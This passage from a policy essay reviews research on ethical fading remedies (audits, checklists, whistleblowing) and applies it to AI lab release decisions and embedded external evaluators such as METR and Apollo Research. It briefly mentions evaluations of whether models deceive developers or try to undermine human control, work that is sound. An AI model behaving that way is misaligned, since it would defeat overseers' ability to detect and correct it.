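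Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman applied the idea to hiring in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016). Participants acting as employers chose people for a maths or verbal task after learning the candidates' gender and earlier performance. Those who considered one candidate at a time relied more on stereotypes about which gender is better at the task, while those who compared candidates relied more on past performance. Comparing candidates drew attention to the relevant information without any instruction about fairness.

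A 2009 study by Paharia, Kassam, Greene and Bazerman is closer to a product decision. In one version of its story, a drug company raises the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. In another, it sells the drug to a smaller company, which raises the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the company more harshly for raising the price itself. People who read both judged the sale more harshly, because they could see that it left patients worse off. A lab that licenses its model to a partner with weaker safeguards might likewise look blameless until somebody compares the outcome with that of a direct release.

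A release committee often considers only one proposal, such as a general launch on Tuesday. Suppose the committee reads that the model gave usable instructions for a cyberattack in 4 of 50 attempts. Few executives could say whether that is high. Now suppose the committee could also launch three weeks later with a new filter, which cut the result to 1 of 50 attempts. The committee can now see that the Tuesday launch is four times as risky on that test, and it has to decide whether three weeks of sales are worth the added risk.

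The basic effect replicates well. In a related finding by Hsee, people who see only one gift consider an expensive scarf more generous than a cheap coat, even though the coat costs more. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments in dozens of laboratories, found an effect at least as large as the original. Vonasch and colleagues mostly reproduced Hsee's findings in 2023, including the reversal when people saw both options. These experiments involve gifts and consumer goods, though, so they support the principle more than its use in ethical decisions.

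Comparing options does not always lead people to the more ethical choice either. In an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, most people who rated two divisions of money separately preferred the one that gave each person $500 over the one that gave them $600 and the other person $800. Most of those who saw the two together chose the $600. The comparison made the extra $100 obvious and the unfairness less important. A launch file that gives precise revenue for two release dates but only a vague paragraph on harm could make fading worse in the same way. Each date needs the same entry for who might get hurt and how likely that is.

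### Choosing without knowing whom it will hit

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose the principles of a just society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman applied this idea to specific dilemmas in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019). Participants first considered a dilemma as if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected, then answered the ordinary version, in which they knew their own role.

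In one dilemma, participants considered whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save a larger group of pedestrians. Someone who imagines that they could be any of these people is more likely to be a pedestrian, and so has a selfish reason to save the group. Across seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 people in total, participants who first did this exercise were more likely to choose the greater good. They were also more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities. Further experiments indicated that neither the arithmetic of probabilities nor just imagining other people's perspectives could explain the effect.

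A lab might use it to decide whether to release a model now or in two weeks. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing now would be worth $15 to each of a million customers but would also let criminals defraud 2,000 people of $20,000 each. Better safeguards, added during those two weeks, could prevent the fraud. A decision-maker with an equal chance of being any of these people has about a 1 in 500 chance of being a victim. The expected loss from releasing now is about $40 and the expected gain is about $15, so waiting is better.

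With only 500 victims, the expected loss would be about $10 and releasing would be better, at least for someone who doesn't mind a small risk of a large loss. The exercise can therefore support release as well as caution. It gives victims and customers equal weight and leaves out the team's own interest in the launch.

The original team repeated the result during the COVID-19 pandemic. Huang and colleagues asked 414 people whether a hospital's last ventilator should go to a younger patient or to an older one, then repeated the study with 1,276. Older participants tended to oppose favouring the young, but this self-serving pattern disappeared after they reasoned as if they did not know their own age. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues, a largely different group, ran five experiments in which 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant that helped members of a group. People who did not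 know their own position were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off member.

Weidinger and colleagues' result supports the claim that the veil makes people more impartial, but not that it always leads them to maximise total benefit, since helping the worst-off can mean helping fewer people. Bazerman co-authored the 2019 study, the hiring study and the retracted paper on signatures. Data Colada does not suspect him of either fabrication in the retracted paper, but his involvement in all three makes independent tests like Weidinger's more valuable.

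The exercise is incomplete as a remedy for fading because experimenters tell participants who might be harmed, whereas a release team has to work that out. A team that hasn't thought of users in a mental health crisis won't imagine being one of them. Someone has to list the affected groups first, preferably someone with no stake in the launch. The veil also adds less when the feared harm is a catastrophe that would kill the decision-makers too, because they don't have to imagine being potential victims. A team that believes a rival will cause the same harm anyway can reason impartially behind the veil and still decide to release.

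## Independent checks, checklists and protected dissent

Reminders, oaths and reframed questions are meant to change how a decision-maker thinks. Other remedies change who measures the risk, who has to agree to a decision, or what happens to people who object, so they can work even if the decision-maker never notices the harm.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for a false report and could not inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking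 all the readings they reported.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years. Their trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, so a plant could not dismiss an auditor or withhold the fee. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, the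 next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. The colleges found that 59% did.

| | Old rules | New rules |
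|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Auditors under the new rules still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than appeared in the back-checks, so some false reporting continued.

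Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules about six months after the last audits (confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, reports this as a 28% reduction. The size of this effect is much less certain than the improvement in reporting. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

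The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from about 57% to 60%, a difference that chance could explain. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better information seems to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on it.

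The trial is poor evidence about ethical fading itself, because auditors who invented readings knew they were doing so. But the new rules gave auditors the same reason to measure carefully whether or not they saw an ethical issue or thought about the people breathing the smoke.

### Which part did the work?

Every plant under the new rules got all four parts of the package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. The most important may have been random assignment, the back-checks, or paying enough to cover the cost of the work. Testing every combination of the four parts would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small to measure the effects reliably.

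Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get work, even with back-checks. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. These arguments are reasonable, but the trial did not test them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants, interrupting a steady decline. But the bonuses started for all those plants at the same time, so another change at the start of the second year could have caused the rise. Back-checks may also have helped on their own. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old rules reported more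 accurately at other such plants, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check those too.

A regulator that adopts only one part therefore can't count on an 80% improvement. Gujarat's regulator adopted several parts. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, reports that the regulator introduced random assignment and checks on auditors' work in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software made the assignments from March 2015, so neither auditors nor officials had any choice in them.

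India's national rules of 2025 are looser. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may still hire auditors themselves. The rules bar auditors from having financial ties to the companies they inspect, but leave payment to later government guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* says the possible random allocation of auditors reflects the Gujarat trial, but argues that independence also requires rotation, pooled payment and strong penalties for misreporting. Even honest audits may achieve little if nobody follows them up, and nearly half the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in early 2025.

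Copying the Gujarat rules for AI would be harder than copying them for another kind of factory. Two people who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two teams that test the same model for dangerous abilities may get very different results because one is better at drawing those abilities out. A bonus for agreement could then reward both teams for stopping early.

### Surgical checklists

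The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are physical steps, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before surgery. Others require people to talk, with everyone giving their name and role and the surgeon describing what could go wrong. The team asks these questions even when nobody suspects a problem, which makes a checklist a plausible remedy for harms that people overlook.

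Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

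The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes at the eight hospitals could have contributed. Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local investigator who led the project, learned where the hospital was falling short and trained the staff, and a full-time data collector who recorded the results. Even so, the share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%.

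Ontario then made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals introduced a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
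| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds of death after the checklist was introduced were 0.91 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. The checklist may therefore have prevented some deaths, but the result is hard to reconcile with a benefit as large as in 2009, when the odds fell by almost half.

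One explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the checklist without doing all the checks. Almost all the large community hospitals later reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Each hospital counted its own use, often through one of its operating-room nurses, and a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing their hands. The US Army's training reports were almost perfect for a similar reason.

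But 97 of the 101 hospitals had run an educational programme or made some other special effort to introduce the checklist, so most did more than hand out a form. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because their risk of death before the checklist was already lower than the risk at the eight hospitals after it, and about 60% of them went home the same day. Teams may also need more than a few months to learn a new habit.

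A randomised trial in Norway by Haugen and colleagues (2015) suggests that the surgical checklist helps when teams use it. Surgical departments introduced the checklist in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations, though the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that the wider evidence is uneven.

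A completed launch checklist is weak evidence that anyone at a lab asked the questions on it. A manager could learn more by sitting in on a few meetings without notice, or by picking some ticked items and asking to see the test results behind them.

### Requiring two people to approve

Many organisations make two people approve a payment or sign off a risky step. If each of them would miss a problem 20% of the time and they work independently, both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But suppose the second person simply copies the first in three cases out of four. Then both miss it 16% of the time:

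0.2 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.16.

Hospital studies provide some evidence on whether a second check reduces errors. In a trial on geriatric wards, Kruse and colleagues (1992) found about three medication errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse checked them and about two per 1,000 when two nurses did. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at a children's hospital give more than 3,500 doses that required a double check. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases. Nearly always, one nurse had told the other what to expect. These required double checks had no clear link to fewer errors.

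A second signature can even make deliberate wrongdoing easier. Schikora (2011) had students play officials who could accept bribes, and corruption rose when two officials had to decide together. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018) found that people lied more about a die roll after discussing it in a group, even when each person's pay depended only on their own report. People can reassure each other that everyone lies. This fits the experiments in which pairs of players lied together for money.

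At a lab, the second approver should write down their own assessment of the risk before seeing the first approver's. It also helps if the two don't share a bonus for launching on time. Otherwise the second approval may add little beyond another person to hold responsible.

### Declaring a conflict of interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether disclosing an adviser's interests remedies biased advice by letting people allow for those interests. Students saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and guessed the coins' value, earning more for accurate guesses. Each received advice from another student who had examined the jar more closely.

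Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and they suggested about $16 on average. Others earned more when the guess was high. They suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know about this incentive and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice too little, so they ended up worse off than guessers who did not know.

Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone they had warned. The second explanation resembles moral disengagement, since the adviser treats the disclosure as an excuse. The same researchers found a similar pattern in further experiments published in 2011, but estimating coins in a jar is very different from giving professional advice, where an adviser has a reputation to lose.

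Disclosure can work better when people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with their advice, and more of them turned it down when they would have to disclose it. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch date can't easily turn it down after signing the contract. Declaring the bonus at the start of the meeting would leave it in place, and colleagues would have to guess how much it had affected the executive's view of the risk. Having someone else estimate the risk would be safer.

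### When an investigation might fail

People who notice a problem have less reason to report it if they expect the investigation to fail. In Chui and Grieder's *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping*, 384 students in Switzerland played a game for money in groups of three. One player could take 60 points from a second player and keep 40 of them. The victim could pay 15 points to report it. A third player, who had only an imperfect clue about what happened, could pay 5 points to back the report.

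In three versions of the game, the third player's support triggered an investigation that reached the right answer 55%, 85% or 100% of the time. A conviction cut the accused player's total to 40 points and gave the accuser 55 in compensation. In a fourth version, the third player's support led directly to the same punishment and compensation, with no investigation.

| | No investigation | 55% accurate | 85% accurate | 100% accurate |
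|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players who took points | 52.5% | 68.8% | 50.9% | 36.8% |
| Victims who reported it | 93.5% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| Third players who backed a report that matched their clue | 70.3% | 55.1% | 61.5% | 75.0% |

The weak investigation did worse than none on all three measures. Financial incentives can explain much of this, though it also resembles the weak-sanction effect among the polluting managers. Without an investigation, a thief was certain to be punished once the third player backed the victim, whereas with the weak investigation the thief had a 45% chance of escaping punishment. The weak investigation also convicted 45% of the innocent players it examined, so staying honest gave little protection.

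A second experiment, with 360 students, compared only the 55% and 100% versions. Theft fell from 70% to 36% and support for victims rose from 48% to 65%, much as before. Reporting rose only from 76% to 80%, which was not significant. Strong investigations clearly deterred wrongdoing in both experiments, but their effect on victims' willingness to report is uncertain.

Chui and Grieder also found that, before play began, students who faced the perfect investigation considered taking points slightly more unethical (d = 0.23) and less typical (d = 0.26) than those who faced the weak one. After ten rounds, the difference in how typical it seemed had grown to 1.04. This challenges the idea that sanctions make people think only about what they could lose. A sanction that clearly works may also strengthen people's sense that the conduct is wrong.

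A lab's reporting channel would resemble the 55% version if the people running it could not see the launch file or question the executives. But the game leaves out much of what makes real reporting difficult. Players were anonymous and lost a few points for reporting, not their careers. The victims also knew exactly what had happened to them, while an employee may only suspect that a model is dangerous.

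### Blowing the whistle and speaking up

Few people report misconduct when it means defying somebody in charge. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) had an experimenter ask 149 students to write an enthusiastic statement recruiting others for an obviously harmful study. The students could report the study to an ethics committee by putting a form in a mailbox. About 77% wrote the statement, 14% refused, and only 9% reported it. Yet when the researchers described the situation to other students, nearly two-thirds predicted that they would report it. A lab should therefore not rely much on its staff saying they would speak up.

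Employees expose some serious wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them. In most cases where the employee's name was known, that person claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed as a result. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. The law often lets whistleblowers in health care keep part of the money the government recovers, which may explain the difference, though health care frauds may also be easier for staff to see.

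There is better evidence that workers report more when retaliation would cost them less money. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that workers filed more safety complaints with the federal regulator when American states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Internal reports seem useful too. Stubben and Welch (2020) found that companies whose staff made more use of internal hotlines later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. The hotlines may not be the cause, though, because a company that handles complaints well may simply be better run.

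Encouraging people to dissent without protecting them may not achieve much. Raemer and colleagues (2016) trained anaesthetists to challenge colleagues, then put them in a simulated operation that gave them reasons to do so. There was no clear evidence that they spoke up more often than anaesthetists who had not yet had the training.

Having one ally helps people resist a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, actors all gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and the real participants went along with them about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5%. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that an appointed devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than a person who really disagreed. A lab might therefore do better to find people who have doubts about a launch and invite them to the meeting than to appoint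 somebody to argue against it.

Speaking up can alert decision-makers to a harm they overlooked, but it does not help if they can overrule the objection without telling anyone else. If every written safety objection had gone automatically to NASA's senior officials before the Challenger launch, nobody at Marshall would have had to decide whether to pass on the engineers' warning. A lab could adopt the same rule with little effort, though it would not help where the most senior executives are the ones who want to release the model.

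### The remedies rated

The table rates the evidence for each remedy, including those from earlier sections. A "strong" design is a large randomised test, and a "weak" one is small or lacks a proper comparison. "Medium" distance means professionals were doing real or simulated work in an organisation, and "far" means people were playing games, answering questions or making everyday choices. None of the studies tested a remedy on an AI release, so none counts as "near".

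| Remedy | Result | Design | Replication | Setting | Distance from an AI release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors assigned, paid and back-checked independently | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance | Strong | One trial | Factories | Medium |
| Safety checklist | Large gains in some hospitals, no clear gain in Ontario | Moderate | Mixed | Hospitals | Medium |
| Second approver | May catch errors if independent, but can encourage collusion | Moderate | Mixed | Hospital wards and bribery games | Medium to far |
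| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | More reports | Moderate, without random assignment | Some support from different methods | Companies | Medium |
| Training to speak up | No clear effect | Moderate | One trial described | Simulated operations | Medium |
| Accurate investigations | Less wrongdoing, unclear effect on reporting | Moderate | Main result repeated by the same team | Student games | Far |
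| Disclosure of conflicts | Can make advice worse, but may lead people to avoid conflicts | Moderate | Repeated by the same researchers | Guessing games | Far |
| Penalties large enough to deter | Better conduct while they last | Moderate | Fairly consistent | Student games and after-school centres | Far |
| Honesty oath | Small improvement | Strong | Good | Online tax game | Far |
| General moral reminder | No effect | Strong | Original result failed | Student puzzles | Far |
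| Signing at the top of a form | No effect | Strong | Original result failed, paper retracted | Self-reports for money | Far |
| General ethics training | Better test scores, little sign of better conduct | Weak | Mixed | Companies and universities | Medium |
| Class on one specific act | Students bought less meat | Strong | One supportive follow-up | University | Far |
| Comparing options side by side | Changes which facts people weigh, for better or worse | Moderate | Good for consumer choices, less clear for ethics | Written choices | Far |
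| Veil of ignorance | More impartial choices | Strong | Good, including a largely different team | Written dilemmas and games | Far |
| More time to decide | No clear effect on honesty | Moderate | Conflicting | Dice games | Far |
| Describing losses as gains | Almost no effect on cheating | Strong | Earlier results not confirmed | Online tasks for small sums | Far |
| Avoiding a business label | More cooperation | Moderate | Some support | Two-player games | Far |
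| Empathy for the person at risk | Cancelled the effect of a business label | Weak | One experiment described | Two-player game | Far |
| Thinking about bad outcomes first | Stopped small lies from growing | Weak | One experiment described | Student tasks | Far |

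## Outside checks on AI labs and how to strengthen them

The Gujarat audit reform made false reports much rarer, partly because factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. Frontier labs have recently given outside assessors much deeper access, but the labs still choose which assessors get it.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before launch. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do damage while a company is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

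### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything they are based on. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

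Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can make METR remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other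 developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

METR has also caught problems that ordinary readers could not have seen. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because later evidence supported it.

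In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was making its research faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, in the private version of the report, the company called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement is accurate for that figure, but few readers would guess from it that the figure was so close to two.

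In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after that date.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

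In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out the terms of its six-week study of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI pays for computing, but Transluce accepts no fee. Transluce writes its own report, and OpenAI can request redactions.

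Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that unreleased models worried them most, so this restriction covers the models the public has most reason to ask about. The full findings, including those Transluce can't publish, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice. Under the publication rules quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.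 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

METR will look for misconduct by models during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

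### The White House accord and the law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, so the auditors may start work before those standards are set. OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, which suggests that a company can comply while choosing its own assessors and limiting what they see.

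California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though they do not have to involve any. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

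The law also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, either to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on a product team who sees a problem may not be protected.

California holds each AI developer to a framework that the developer writes itself, so the developer has a reason to promise little. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose, and the document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, called Anthropic's separate compliance framework weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and said it had no binding provisions on internal use.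 Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. A lab can therefore put its strictest promises in a document that California may be unable to enforce.

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code must report on a model's risks to the EU's AI Office when they put it on the market. They must also have independent outsiders test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search and find nobody qualified. They also promise not to retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or make it restrict or withdraw a model.

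Three major proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

### Who chooses, pays, checks and acts

The table compares current arrangements. "Gap" marks a point where the company being examined keeps control, or where nothing ensures that the check happens or has any effect.

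| | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who back-checks | Who controls publication | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic (gap) | METR takes no fee, but depends on Anthropic for access (partial gap) | METR checks some of Anthropic's claims, but no second team checks METR (gap) | METR, though Anthropic decides what to redact (gap) | Bad publicity, but METR can't stop a release (gap) |
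| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI (gap) | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI supplies computing and access (partial gap) | No routine second check (gap) | Assessors, within OpenAI's limits (gap) | Transluce's full report goes to a board committee, but assessors can't stop a release (gap) |
| White House accord | Each company (gap) | Each company (gap) | No announced rule (gap) | No announced rule (gap) | No announced penalty (gap) |
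| California's SB 53 | No assessor required (gap) | No rule (gap) | No routine check (gap) | The developer, which may redact trade secrets (gap) | A fine of up to $1 million per violation (partial gap) |
| EU code and AI Act | The developer, from qualified outsiders (gap) | Normally the developer (gap) | The AI Office can run its own tests, but not routinely (partial gap) | The developer publishes a summary, while the AI Office sees more | Large fines, restriction or withdrawal |

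The EU has the strongest penalties, but it relies on the developer to find the assessor. The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI have a much closer view but no power to act on what they find. If METR had concluded in July that a model was too dangerous to use, Anthropic could have disagreed and used it anyway.

### Assignment, fees and back-checks

The companies in the accord could let a body that none of them controls, preferably a public one, choose the assessors. It would keep a list of qualified teams and their conflicts of interest, then assign each job at random to a suitable team. The draw would have to account for expertise, since a biosecurity team can't judge whether software monitoring works. Assessors could also rotate every few years, though Gujarat's experience under its old rules suggests that rotation alone would not be enough.

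The same body could pay assessors from a common pool. If each of the six companies needed six assessors, at $500,000 a year each including support, the total would be $18 million a year. Back-checks might add another $4 million. Each company's share would be under $4 million a year, compared with OpenAI's reported revenue of $6.7 billion for one recent quarter.

METR and Transluce already avoid some of the conflict of interest by refusing fees. But they can't do this work without access, and a lab can stop granting access much as a factory could stop hiring an auditor. A pooled fee would not change that, so access agreements should run for a fixed term, and a lab should need the assigning body's consent to end one early.

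Back-checks, in which a second team compares a random 20% of the factual claims in a safety report with the original records, could test both the lab and its assessor. If 10 of a report's 200 claims were wrong, a random sample of 40 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the errors. If only one claim were wrong, the chance would be just 20%, so the team should also check every claim that the release decision depends on. This process would find errors like Anthropic's miscounted survey answer.

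Many safety claims are too vague to check in this way. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should first produce much more evidence. A back-checker can establish whether a model succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts, but not whether it is "adequately aligned". Labs could help by listing the factual claims behind each conclusion and the records that support each claim.

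When the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a bonus for agreement could reward both teams for stopping early. The assigning body should instead reward the second team for drawing out an ability that the first one missed. For matters of record, it can reward accuracy.

An independent referee with access to the confidential material could settle disputes over redactions within a fixed time. The company would have to show how publication would cause harm, and the assessor could always publish its conclusion and describe what it had removed. The same rule should cover models a company uses only internally.

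Finally, companies should agree in advance on what happens after a bad finding. If an assessor can't rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the company might have to pause wider use until it adds the required safeguards or a regulator accepts its reasons for going ahead. Without such a rule, more honest audits may change little, as the Gujarat trial suggested.

### Scarce assessors, secrets and speed

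Few people are qualified to do this work, and METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its study of Anthropic's research took about 27.5 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). Ten studies of that size a year at each of six companies would take 1,650 person-weeks, or about 35 people working full-time. That is a small workforce for such a rich industry, but training it may take years. Smaller studies may be enough until then. Under the EU's code, a shortage of qualified assessors can excuse a company from outside testing altogether. A pooled fund that paid for training would make it harder for companies to use that excuse.

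A small field also makes independence difficult. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab staff. METR's published criticisms show that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic. But METR agreed in both reviews that the risk was low, so the reviews don't show what would happen if it wanted to stop a profitable launch. Assigning evaluators at random can't remove these social ties, but it would make it harder for a lab to choose a friendly evaluator.

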